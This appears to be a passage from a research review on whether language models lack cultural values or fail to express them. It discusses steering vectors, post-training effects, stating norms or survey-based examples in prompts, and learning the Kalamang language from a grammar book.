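Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining survives post-training, so their counts can't show whether a value is missing. A model post-trained on a reasoning dataset with almost no cultural content may still have what it learned about Peru in pretraining.

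### Knowledge that appears when the prompt names a country

GPT-4o answers that a pumpkin is orange when asked in Japanese, but green, the usual colour in Japan, when the question specifies that country. Veselovsky and colleagues use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to illustrate the gap in accuracy between English questions that state the country and local-language questions that don't. They measured this gap in seven models with 11,974 two-option questions covering the United States, France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh. One option was American and the other came from the country in question. They stated the country by putting a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" before the question. The gap was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for Aya-8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 35 points for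 Gemma-2-9B to 22 for Gemma-2-27B, and from 37 for the smaller Llama model to 20 for the larger one.

The results for Gemma-2-9B show that the benefit depended heavily on the type of question.

| Questions | Example of the options | Local answers, no country stated | Local answers, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's city | Chicago or Istanbul | 43% | 100% |
| The user's name | Bill or Sergey | 61% | 91% |
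| Local customs, written by OpenAI's o1-preview | Whiskey or rakı | 56% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | Two ways to celebrate a festival | 75% | 86% |

The largest gains, on the city questions, are the weakest evidence of unexpressed knowledge, because adding "I live in Turkey" practically gives away the answer. Without that context, a model can only guess where the user lives, since someone who writes in Turkish may live in Chicago. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions when they gave no context. The gain was only 11 points on CulturalBench, which is closer to questions about values.

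Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to bring out local answers without naming a country in the prompt. They recorded Gemma's internal activity on questions with and without the sentence about where the user lives, and calculated the average difference. They then added this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activity while it answered questions that didn't state a country. A vector derived only from questions about names raised the share of local answers from 43 to 67 percent for cities and from 56 to 64 percent for customs. The name questions contain nothing about local drinks, so the answers about drinks must have come from the model's weights. On CulturalBench, however, the gain was less than two points.

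The vector may have worked partly by pushing the model away from the American option, since vectors averaged from other cultures also raised the share of local answers. But this can't fully explain the improvement, because Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar one when each option came from a different culture.

### How post-training can hide a value

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026) concludes that safety training can suppress cultural knowledge that a model still has. Post-training doesn't affect every model the same way, though. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning made Llama and Qwen more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms.

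Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B with three successive versions of Tulu 3, an assistant built from it. Each model simulated World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, using descriptions of about 60 words that included each respondent's general values. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. For the pretrained model, the ratio was 1.21 for five Western countries and 1.22 for the other seven. After instruction tuning, it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others, and the later training stages changed these ratios little.

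If thin training text alone had made the answers for Nigeria or Bangladesh too uniform, the pretrained model's answers should have been too uniform as well, but they varied widely. That spread doesn't prove that the model had learned much about these countries, because random guesses would also vary. Its accuracy was 50.3 percent, below the 52.6 percent from always giving each question's most common answer. But its distribution of answers was the closest to the real one of all the models tested, which is unlikely to result from pure guessing. The pretrained model also received a differently formatted prompt, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

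A question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife gives a clearer example of something a model has learned but doesn't express. GPT-4o gave the same answer for every simulated respondent, while real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). When Ziaei asked GPT-4o for a distribution of answers and sampled from it, the answers varied, but accuracy fell by 12 points. The model had evidently learned something about how people disagree. Safety training may not have caused the identical answers, because "never" is the most common answer overall, and a model making a single best guess might choose it every time.

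Post-training can also keep a model from expressing a value even when directly told to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained each copy of a model to choose one side, then told it to follow the other. The models did so easily at first, but complied less often the more they were trained, even on topics left out of the training.

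To find out why, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model which option matched it. They reasoned that a model that recognised the right option but still chose the other was refusing to follow the instruction, while a model that couldn't recognise it had lost the ability to follow it. In most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed the recognition test. This doesn't prove that the model no longer understood the other side, because a question counted as recognised only if the model matched both sides correctly. A model that always picked the option it had been trained to pick would fail every time, even if it understood both descriptions. Some versions that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

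Dierking and colleagues then gave the most heavily trained Llama models a small amount of further training on recognition questions. Both recognition and the ability to follow the instruction rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. This quick recovery suggests the models had retained the distinction between the two sides. However, Dierking and colleagues point out that the two tasks had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other. Their one-sided training was also much narrower than ordinary post-training. Even so, the result shows why a failed persona prompt isn't enough to establish that a value is missing.

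### Telling the two apart

Four tests could help researchers distinguish a missing value from an unexpressed one.

| Test | If the value is missing | If the value is unexpressed | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show members' answer beside plausible alternatives and ask which is theirs | The model does little better than chance | The model often picks the right one | Implausible alternatives, or a trained habit of picking one kind of answer |
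| Add a local cue that doesn't contain the answer, such as the name of a dish | Answers hardly improve | Answers move toward members' own | The cue may only rule out the American option |
| Ask the pretrained version of the model | It fails too | It may do better than the assistant | Pretrained models often follow instructions poorly |
| Train the model briefly on other topics from the same community | The gain stays close to those topics | The gain spreads to other topics | Some topics are similar enough for the model to infer one from another |

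Success on these tests is more informative than failure. If a model repeatedly identifies a community's answer among plausible alternatives, it must have learned that answer or something that lets it infer it. If it fails, the value could be missing, but the model could also have misunderstood the question or learned a strong habit of answering differently. For open models, searching the training documents can strengthen the case that the value is missing.

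Which explanation is more likely also depends on the size of the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from those it stored but couldn't recall. Among models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that the model hadn't stored fell from 85 to 23 percent as size increased. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts, so most of their errors were failures of recall. A small model that gets a fact about a culture wrong may well never have learned it, while a leading model is more likely to have failed to recall it, at least for the kind of general facts in the test.

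### Practices that few people write about

These results don't mean that a leading model has learned 95 percent of the world's customs. Test builders usually need a written source for the right answers, so their tests tend to leave out customs that nobody has written down. Veselovsky and colleagues took their cities from Wikipedia and most of their names from a website about names. The website had no list for Bangladesh, so they asked GPT-4o for one. They also had o1-preview write the questions on local customs. A model is unlikely to write a good question about a custom it has never learned, so this part of the test favours customs that models already know.

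This makes the good results for Bangladesh less reassuring. When told the country, Gemma-2-9B gave the local answer to 88 percent of the questions about Bangladesh and 90 percent of those about France. The similar scores show that the model could use well-known facts about both countries, but not that it had learned as much about how people in Bangladesh settle a family quarrel as about how people in France do.

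How well a country is documented overall also matters less than how well the particular practice is documented. In the 90-society study, GPT-5 estimated differences in norms for the same countries fairly well for kissing but poorly for reading a newspaper. Sahu and colleagues found that most cultural content at every stage consists of facts and general references, with less about values and behaviour. A model may therefore have learned a country's festivals and dishes without learning who should speak first at a funeral there.

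A model can sometimes answer correctly about a practice its training data doesn't describe by generalising from neighbouring communities. A good test would therefore focus on practices that neighbouring communities don't share. Members of a community could write questions about many such practices, and researchers could search an open training corpus for descriptions of each one. They could then give the model the same persona prompt for every question. If the prompt improved only the answers about practices described in the corpus, the model probably never learned the others.

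## Putting the norm itself in the prompt

A developer can describe a practice in the prompt even if the model never learned it. In a fictional mountain valley, for example, people wait nine days after a funeral before returning tools borrowed from the dead person's household. No training text mentions the custom, so no persona prompt could bring it out, but a developer can state it in one sentence. If a user whose neighbour's funeral was on Monday then asks whether to return the neighbour's ladder on Thursday, the model can answer from that sentence alone.

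Requests are harder when the user asks for help planning the week and mentions the funeral and the ladder without connecting them, or when the user owes the neighbour money, which the sentence in the prompt doesn't cover. Researchers have tested simple questions a good deal, requests that leave the facts unconnected a little, and situations the sentence doesn't cover hardly at all.

### From a country to a value to a rule

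Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) compared a stated rule with a country label in *NormAd*, a collection of etiquette stories that Kamruzzaman and colleagues later used to test personas. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with community members. GPT-4 turned them into stories without naming the countries.

In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to classify this as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. The prompt adds the country (Egypt), the country and an abstract value (appreciation for the host's effort), or a rule (leave a little food on the plate). Given the rule, the model doesn't need training data about Egypt to classify what Michael did.

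| What the prompt adds | Three best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Rule | 71.3–87.6% | 95.6% |

With the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6 percent and Mistral-7B 81.8 percent, each at least 25 points higher than with the country alone. This is good evidence that stating a norm can improve scores in a way that naming a country can't. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories, and the best score given in the study's abstract, below 82 percent, excludes it.

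Putting the value in the prompt helped much less, and Michael's story suggests why. He cleared his plate because he appreciated the host's effort, so someone can know a value without knowing which behaviour expresses it. In the valley, "respect for the bereaved" might lead a thoughtful neighbour to return the ladder at once with a card.

The human figures come from small groups. Two graduate students judged 480 stories when given the rule, and nine students from India, China and South Korea each judged 12 stories from their own country when given the value. The models are also old. GPT-4o mini and Gemma2-27B, which Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested, did slightly better when given only a country, but they date from 2024 as well. Current models would probably score much higher when given the rule, because it turns the task into reading comprehension.

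Neutral stories come closer to testing whether a model can tell when a rule applies, because the rule in the prompt is unrelated to what the character did. In one, Alex offers part of a meal to a friend who turns up unexpectedly, while the rule says that it's fine to compliment food whatever one thinks of it. Even with the rule, the five best models averaged only 42 percent on neutral stories, compared with 98 percent for people. Rao and colleagues suspect that the models are overconfident and tend to agree. But most people would call sharing a meal acceptable, so a model that answered "yes" may have misunderstood what the test means by "neutral" rather than applied the rule too broadly. The models' scores also varied widely. If a third of the stories are neutral, GPT-4 must have got at least 63 percent of them right to reach its overall score.

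### Health advice for people who keep or reject a norm

A user may not care about every custom of their culture. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by simulating users who keep some of their culture's norms and reject others. It includes ten users for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), and five models answered 52 questions from online health forums for each user. The norms come from health profiles by Mosaica, an organisation that also helped to produce the Cultural Atlas.

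Each simulated user accepts or rejects each of the culture's values at random, and these choices determine the norms:

norm score = (values accepted − values rejected) / number of values behind the norm

The user follows the norm if the score is positive and rejects it if the score is negative. If the score is zero, the norm is neutral and is left out of the evaluation. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to question a health adviser rests on respect for authority and on politeness. A user who accepts both values follows the norm, one who rejects both rejects it, and one who accepts only one is neutral. This produces varied users, but they may not be realistic, because real people's values tend to be correlated.

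For each norm that a user follows or rejects, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation on how an answer should take it into account. GPT-5.2 then checked which recommendations each model's answer met. The follow rate is the share of recommendations met for norms that users follow, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms they reject.

The models answered the health question under four conditions. In the first, they saw only the question. In the second, they first saw 18 earlier conversations that showed the user's habits, though the user never named a culture. The third added an instruction to look for cultural cues in those conversations and adapt to them. In the fourth, the prompt stated each norm and whether the user followed it. The table gives follow rates and then avoid rates, in percent.

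| Model | Question alone | Earlier conversations | Conversations and instruction | Norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 / 47.3 | 6.5 / 51.7 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 22.2 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 / 38.2 | 4.9 / 45.3 | 10.5 / 46.9 | 26.7 / 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 / 38.2 | 4.4 / 46.0 | 5.1 / 46.4 | 23.7 / 27.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 / 39.7 | 2.6 / 37.9 | 3.8 / 39.0 | 14.5 / 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.4 / 28.6 | 6.2 / 43.7 | 6.4 / 13.6 | 0.9 / 0.9 |

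(Qwen often produced long reasoning but no answer when the prompt contained extra context, so its last two columns mean little.)

Stating the norms raised the follow rate far more than the conversations did, with or without the instruction. Varadarajan and colleagues also report follow rates of roughly 0 to 7 percent for individual cultures, but they don't say which condition these rates come from. The rates fit the conversations, where the five models average 4.9 percent, but not the prompts that state the norms.

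The avoid rates look much better, but they were already 29 to 47 percent when the models were given no information about the user. A model that has no training data on the valley's custom will tell everyone to return the ladder whenever it suits them, which happens to be right for a user who rejects the custom. Varadarajan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that ordinary Western advice already suits people who reject non-Western norms.

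The change from the first column is therefore a better measure of adaptation than the rate itself, and it reverses the comparison. Stating the norms raised the follow rate by 13 to 25 points for every model except Qwen. Among the same models, it raised the avoid rate by only 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.2 for Gemini, and lowered it by 10.5 for DeepSeek and 14.2 for Llama. Perhaps a list of norms draws a model's attention to all of them, including those the user rejects. If so, telling a model that a user doesn't fast during Ramadan could produce advice about fasting.

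The high avoid rates also explain why Varadarajan and colleagues found that models adapted less to users who followed more norms. The paper suggests that models treat such users as outliers, but a model could treat all users the same way and still produce this pattern. With GPT-5.2's rates from the earlier conversations, a user who follows eight norms and rejects two would get a score of 15.5 percent, and one who follows two and rejects eight would get 42.7 percent.

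Even with the norms stated in the prompt, no model met more than 27 percent of the recommendations for norms that users follow. This may make the models look worse than they are. The Afghan norms include preferring a woman for sensitive matters, fasting during Ramadan and worrying that health information will spread through the community, and an answer about a skin rash that dealt with all of them would be strange. Varadarajan and colleagues had no answers from doctors or community members for comparison, so nobody knows what a good score would be. GPT-5.2's judgments are also rough. In a check of 50 responses, it agreed with the two human annotators 64 and 62 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 percent of the time.

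Some of the norms also conflict with good medical advice. One Chinese norm is that a person may stop taking prescribed medicine once the symptoms subside. A model given this norm should probably explain why the patient needs to finish the course, but it shouldn't endorse the practice. The prompt includes the norm but no guidance on how to weigh it against the patient's health.

### Using what the model has worked out

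The earlier conversations in CCBENCH required a model to infer a user's norms and then use them, so a low score could come from failing at either step. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested the steps separately with a much simpler convention, units of measurement. The researchers wrote conversations containing hints about which of ten countries the user came from, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac. The user then asked about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. The prompt told the model to give an answer that suited the user, and the researchers checked whether the model chose the right unit. In a separate test, they asked the model where the user was from.

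With one hint, the best model in each family named the right country around 80 percent of the time, and with two hints it was almost always right. The choice of units improved much more slowly as hints were added. When told to infer the user's background before answering, the larger models chose units about as accurately as they had identified the country. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still did worse.

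So the larger models knew where the user was from and which units people use there, but often didn't use that knowledge to choose units unless the prompt told them to. Units aren't values, though, and each country in the test had a standard answer. A similar instruction in CCBENCH raised follow rates by less than six points. CCBENCH's health questions were open-ended and the norms less familiar, so the models had more to get wrong.

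In the valley, this would be the request for help planning the week. A model might explain the custom correctly when asked and still put "return ladder" on Thursday's list. Telling it to check each task against the stated customs before writing the plan might prevent this.

### When another model writes the norms

Few developers have a list of norms ready for every community. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one model to write the relevant norms and gave them to a second model, whose weights stayed fixed. If a user asks about sunscreen for a trip, for example, the first model might add that people at the destination expect modest clothing.

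The researchers took 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions from a dataset built partly on NormAd. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn the norms into situations in which someone was about to act, had followed the norm or had broken it. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to recover the norm from the situation. The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark that lists the norms a good answer should reflect. Coverage is the share of answers that mention at least one of these norms, and faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims about norms that match the list. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B wrote all the answers in the table.

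| Source of the norms in the prompt | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Keyword search of the training norms | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained, with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, untrained | 84.3% | 49.4% |

(Here "untrained" means without the special training on norms.)

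Having a model write out norms before the answer produced most of the gain in coverage and needed no special training. Training added more to faithfulness than to coverage, but it is uncertain whether it works better than giving the untrained model three examples. When two people scored the answers to 50 of the questions, the untrained model with examples did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

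The trained model also helped all 14 other models tested on SafeWorld, raising coverage by at least 13.5 points for each. Some of them had 27 billion parameters, three times as many as the model writing the norms. A larger model had probably already learned most of these norms, so part of the improvement must come from stating them explicitly. This fits what Miao and colleagues found with units.

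The special training can't have supplied many of the norms, because it covered about five per country, and searching those norms directly didn't improve the answers. Most of the useful norms must therefore have come from Qwen's pretraining. A norm missing from the pretraining text will usually be missing from the guidance too, and the second model may treat the guidance as authoritative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their quality checks can miss omissions and assumptions shared by the models involved.

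For the user with the ladder, such a model would probably write that mourners appreciate food, brief visits and practical help. All of this is sensible, and it would make returning the ladder on Thursday look considerate.

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, compared norms from a model's memory with norms based on outside information. They asked three reasoning models to write norms for 18 countries on each of 13 topics from the World Values Survey. In one version the models received only the topic and the country, and in the other they also saw the country's most common answers to five survey questions on the topic. The researchers then put the norms in the prompt, tested the models on the remaining questions, and scored from 0 to 100 how close their answers were to each country's most common ones.

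| Model | Score without norms | Change with norms from memory | Change with norms from survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | −0.03 | +0.44 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | +0.64 | +1.67 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | +0.85 | +2.69 |

All the gains are small, but norms based on survey answers helped more in every model. Each model wrote both sets of norms, so the difference comes from the five answers and how the model interpreted them. (Giving a model the answers themselves is a different method, learning from examples.) The survey answers describe real people, so this approach can add something the training text lacked. Adding the less common answers in order of popularity mostly removed the benefit. This may be because the score measures only how close a model is to the majority answer.

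The survey still covers only the questions someone thought to ask, so somebody who knows the valley's custom has to write the sentence that describes it in the prompt.

### What one sentence leaves open

Suppose a resident of the valley has written the sentence and the developer has put it in the prompt. The user now asks four things.

| Question | Does the sentence settle it? | What else the answer depends on |
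|---|---|---|
| May I take his ladder back on Thursday? | Yes | Nothing |
| May I send his widow the money I owed him? | No | The reason for the custom |
| His widow's roof is leaking and she has asked for the ladder. May I take it to her? | No | Exceptions, and who can grant them |
| I promised him that he would have it back this week. Should I keep my promise? | Apparently, but perhaps not | How the custom weighs against a promise |

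The question about money shows why repeating the rule wouldn't help. The custom might exist to spare the family visitors, in which case a bank transfer is fine. Or people might feel that giving things back closes their dealings with the dead man too soon, in which case a transfer is as bad as a visit. Most mourning customs that a model has read about might be meant to leave families in peace, so it might give the first reason a weight of 80 percent. Both reasons predict the sentence about tools equally well, so by Bayes' rule, reading it doesn't change the weights, however firmly the developer words it. If the valley's real reason is the second, the model will probably give the wrong advice even though it follows the stated rule.

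The developer could ask the resident for the reason and add it to the prompt. This would settle the question about money but not the one about the roof. Perhaps the widow can waive the custom, perhaps only her husband's eldest brother can, or perhaps she would never have asked. A model can guess from general ideas about kindness and emergencies, and will often guess well, since people in the valley presumably don't want their neighbours to get wet. But it bases that guess on what it learned from other communities, just as it would have without the sentence.

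The promise is the hardest case. The sentence seems to forbid returning the ladder, but it doesn't say whether people in the valley consider a promise to a dead man more important than the nine days. They might disagree about it. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen et al., 2025) argues that current evaluations don't show whether models can apply norms consistently and reconcile conflicts between them. NORMCRAFT has no explicit way to resolve such conflicts.

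When the stated norm doesn't settle a question, a good answer would say what the custom covers and suggest asking the family or an older neighbour. A model that also suggested this for the simple question about Thursday would be useless, so a test has to include both kinds. Residents could write pairs of questions, one that a stated norm settles and one just outside it, and a model would get credit only for handling both correctly. NormAd's neutral stories are too easy for this purpose because the rule and the story are often unrelated. It is much easier to tell that a rule about compliments doesn't apply to sharing lunch than to tell whether a rule about ladders applies to money.

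## Putting examples in the prompt: survey answers and an unseen language

The resident of the valley could also tell the developer about real cases. Suppose she remembers a man who owed a dead neighbour money and waited until the tenth day to pay the widow. Perhaps nine debtors in ten would wait that long if the custom exists so that people don't close their dealings with the dead too soon, but only one in ten if it exists to spare the family visitors. The rule alone didn't change the weights of these two reasons. By Bayes' theorem, this single case raises the weight of the first reason from 20 to 69 percent, and a second case like it raises the weight to 95 percent. The numbers are invented, and the model still needs to have learned of both reasons.

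So examples can convey something that the person giving them never stated. Most tests of whether models infer this have used survey answers, which are much simpler than stories about debts.

### Five answers from the same country

In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) ran an early test with 237 statements adapted from the WVS, such as "Religion is _ to me", each with two possible answers. They first gave the model each statement alone, ten times. If any answer differed from the one most people in a given country had chosen, they tried again with five demonstrations before the statement. Each demonstration was another statement completed with that country's majority answer.

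The researchers picked demonstrations at random from all survey categories, at random from the test statement's category, or by how much wording each shared with the test statement. Picking by shared wording across all categories worked best. With these demonstrations, Llama3-8B moved closer to the American majority on 73 percent of the 117 statements it had sometimes got wrong. On most of the statements that improved, the share of wrong answers fell by 80 to 100 percent.

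Choenni and Shutova repeated the test in 13 other languages, each paired with one country, such as Romanian with Romania. Each model answered only in languages it supports, so Llama3-8B and Mistral 7B answered only in English, German and Romanian.

| Model | Improved, English | Improved, other languages | Got worse, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 73% | 67–76% | 16–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 59–67% | 16–33% |
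| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 53–72% | 13–24% |
| CommandR 35B | 65% | 59–72% | 5–11% |
| BLOOMz 7B | 51% | 49–69% | 24–39% |

A statement counts as improved if even one more answer in ten matches the majority, so some of these gains are due to chance. A model that picked between the two options at random would improve on 41 percent of statements from one run to the next and get worse on another 41 percent. BLOOMz wasn't far from chance, improving on 51 percent of the English statements and getting worse on 31 percent. Chance can't explain CommandR's results, since it improved on 65 percent and got worse on only 8 percent. The test also left out the statements that a model had already answered correctly all ten times, where the demonstrations could only have made its answers worse. For Llama3-8B, these were about half of the set.

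The demonstrations were often very close to the test statement. In one case, Llama3-8B had to say whether it had confidence in the government, after demonstrations about the press, the banks, the courts, the police and parliament. In another, it had to say whether immigration increases the risk of terrorism, and all five demonstrations were about the effects of immigration. A model can get these right by continuing a pattern, without having learned anything about the United States. When Choenni and Shutova asked for explanations, Llama3-8B mostly cited such patterns, and occasionally a useless one, such as agreeing because the earlier statements ended in agreement. (A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer, as they point out.)

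Random demonstrations helped less, so the gain doesn't seem to spread far from the topics in the prompt. American values can hardly be missing from Llama3-8B's training text, so the more likely reason is that five unrelated answers give the model little information about whose answers they are. Choenni and Shutova say the method works only if the model already associates some values with others. They compared the demonstrations with a prompt that had none, not with one that named the country, so their results don't show whether five answers help more than the country's name.

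Demonstrations built from majority answers may also describe a rather unusual person. If 60 percent of people hold the majority view on each of five unrelated questions, only 8 percent hold all five majority views. Like other scores that compare single answers, this one also rewards a model for always giving the majority answer. Choenni and Shutova suggest that a model could be less certain where people disagree more.

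### Populations built from real respondents

Abels and colleagues avoided this problem with their value personas, written descriptions based on individual respondents' answers to the ten map questions. For each new question, they took the model's probability for each answer under each persona and averaged these probabilities over a country's personas. Because each persona comes from one person, the simulated population keeps real combinations of views, including unusual ones.

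The table gives the average error of 12 models on 35 questions. The error is the distance between the predicted and real national averages, divided by the length of the answer scale.

| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Typical human" | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Country label | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.170 |
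| Demographic profile | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| Value descriptions | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's answers miss the real average by about one point when the prompt includes value descriptions and by about 1.4 when it includes a country label. The label made the answers for Iceland worse, much as it did for Finland in the study by Tao and colleagues. With value descriptions, the error for Ghana fell to roughly the error for the United Kingdom with the label.

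Some of the 35 questions resemble the ten used in the descriptions. Someone who says God is very important probably attends services, and someone who has signed a petition is more likely to have joined a protest. But the test also covered the police, income equality and army rule, and Abels and colleagues found that the descriptions led to lower errors than the label across a wide range of questions. Compared with the five demonstrations, this is better evidence that information about values can help on topics the prompt doesn't mention.

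The model still has to supply the links between values, and these links don't hold equally well everywhere. Including people's ranking of national goals in the prompt made predictions more accurate for Japan and Sweden but less accurate for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Abels and colleagues also warn that the map's dimensions are well studied, so models may handle them better than less documented values.

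In the same study, the written descriptions did substantially better than the respondents' raw answers presented as examples. Adding the person's nationality helped the raw answers a lot and the descriptions only a little. Part of the descriptions' advantage may come from guidance that the raw answers lacked. The model that wrote the descriptions was instructed to prevent unwarranted conclusions, such as inferring that someone who objects to homosexuality is conservative about everything. Descriptions written without this instruction led to larger errors.

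Even with value descriptions, the models' answers varied much less than people's. Abels and colleagues corrected this afterwards by adjusting the probability of each answer option:

adjusted probability of option k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability and r_k is the option's number on the scale. A T above 1 spreads the answers out, which alone would also pull their average toward the middle of the scale. The second factor prevents this, with β set to keep the average unchanged. They fitted T to human answers on the other questions, and the adjusted distributions came much closer to the real ones. The adjustment adds variety but no information about who in Ghana disagrees with whom.

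### Translating Kalamang from one book

All the countries in these two studies appear somewhere in the training text, so neither study shows what examples can do for a missing value. A translation test that Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023 comes closer to showing this. It uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with "virtually no web presence", according to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long prompts. The model gets a linguist's grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs, and has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

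The usual score is chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results for translation into Kalamang. The best model scored 45.8 when only parts of the book fitted into its prompt, and a linguist working from the same materials scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompt could hold the whole book, later scored 59.1.

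A grammar book contains examples as well as explanations, so a model that seems to learn a language from the book's description of it may be relying on the examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) put the book's translated sentences and word pairs in one file and its explanations in another, and gave each file to Gemini 1.5 Flash separately. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts whole words and word pairs, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

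| In the prompt | Words in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentences for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

(The word counts are approximate and include punctuation.)

The sentences make up less than a fifth of the book, but they led to much better translations than the explanations did, both from Kalamang into English and from English into Kalamang. Adding the explanations to the sentences made no difference for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, a few sentences similar to the one being translated worked better than the whole book.

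For translation into Kalamang, the whole book still scored 3.6 points higher than its sentences alone. Aycock and colleagues give two reasons not to attribute this gap to the book's explanations. First, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations add some of those words. Second, the gap shrank to 0.7 points when they laid out the book's sentences more clearly, with a gloss for each. A gloss labels the parts of a sentence with their meaning or grammatical role, so "sor=at" becomes "fish" plus an object marker.

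Glosses are a kind of grammatical explanation, though. Translation into Kalamang scored 33.7 with the glosses and 26.6 with the same sentences without them. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that the model used grammar attached to a sentence but got little from the book's prose about grammar. The glosses also give each word's meaning, which may have mattered more than the grammar.

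Aycock and colleagues also trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's sentences alone. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book. It scored only 28.6 when translating into English, well below Gemini.

Gemini had already learned some Nepali and Guarani, and giving it a grammar book for these languages either barely helped or made its translations worse. When translating into Guarani, it scored 26.6 with no book, 25.8 with the book's sentences and 22.2 with the whole book.

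### What newer models do with explanations

Later tests mostly confirm that example sentences help more than grammatical explanations. When Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on translating into Kalamang, it had a chrF score of 17.4 with no materials, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. In their tests on another language, the grammar included its example sentences. If the Kalamang grammar did too, 44.7 overstates how much the explanations help on their own.

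In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to use such materials. They rewarded it only for good translations from languages other than Kalamang, and repeated the training with different materials left out of the prompts.

| Materials in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
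|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

(These are chrF scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.)

The grammar book helped least, but each prompt included only two excerpts from it, chosen for their overlap with the sentence, so this is a weak test of how much a good explanation could help. More surprisingly, when Šnajdr and colleagues trained the model to reproduce correct translations, its average score on five unfamiliar languages fell from 18 to 9, although it improved on the languages in the training data. The reward training raised the same average from 18 to 27. Learning particular answers seems to have made the model worse at using a prompt about something new.

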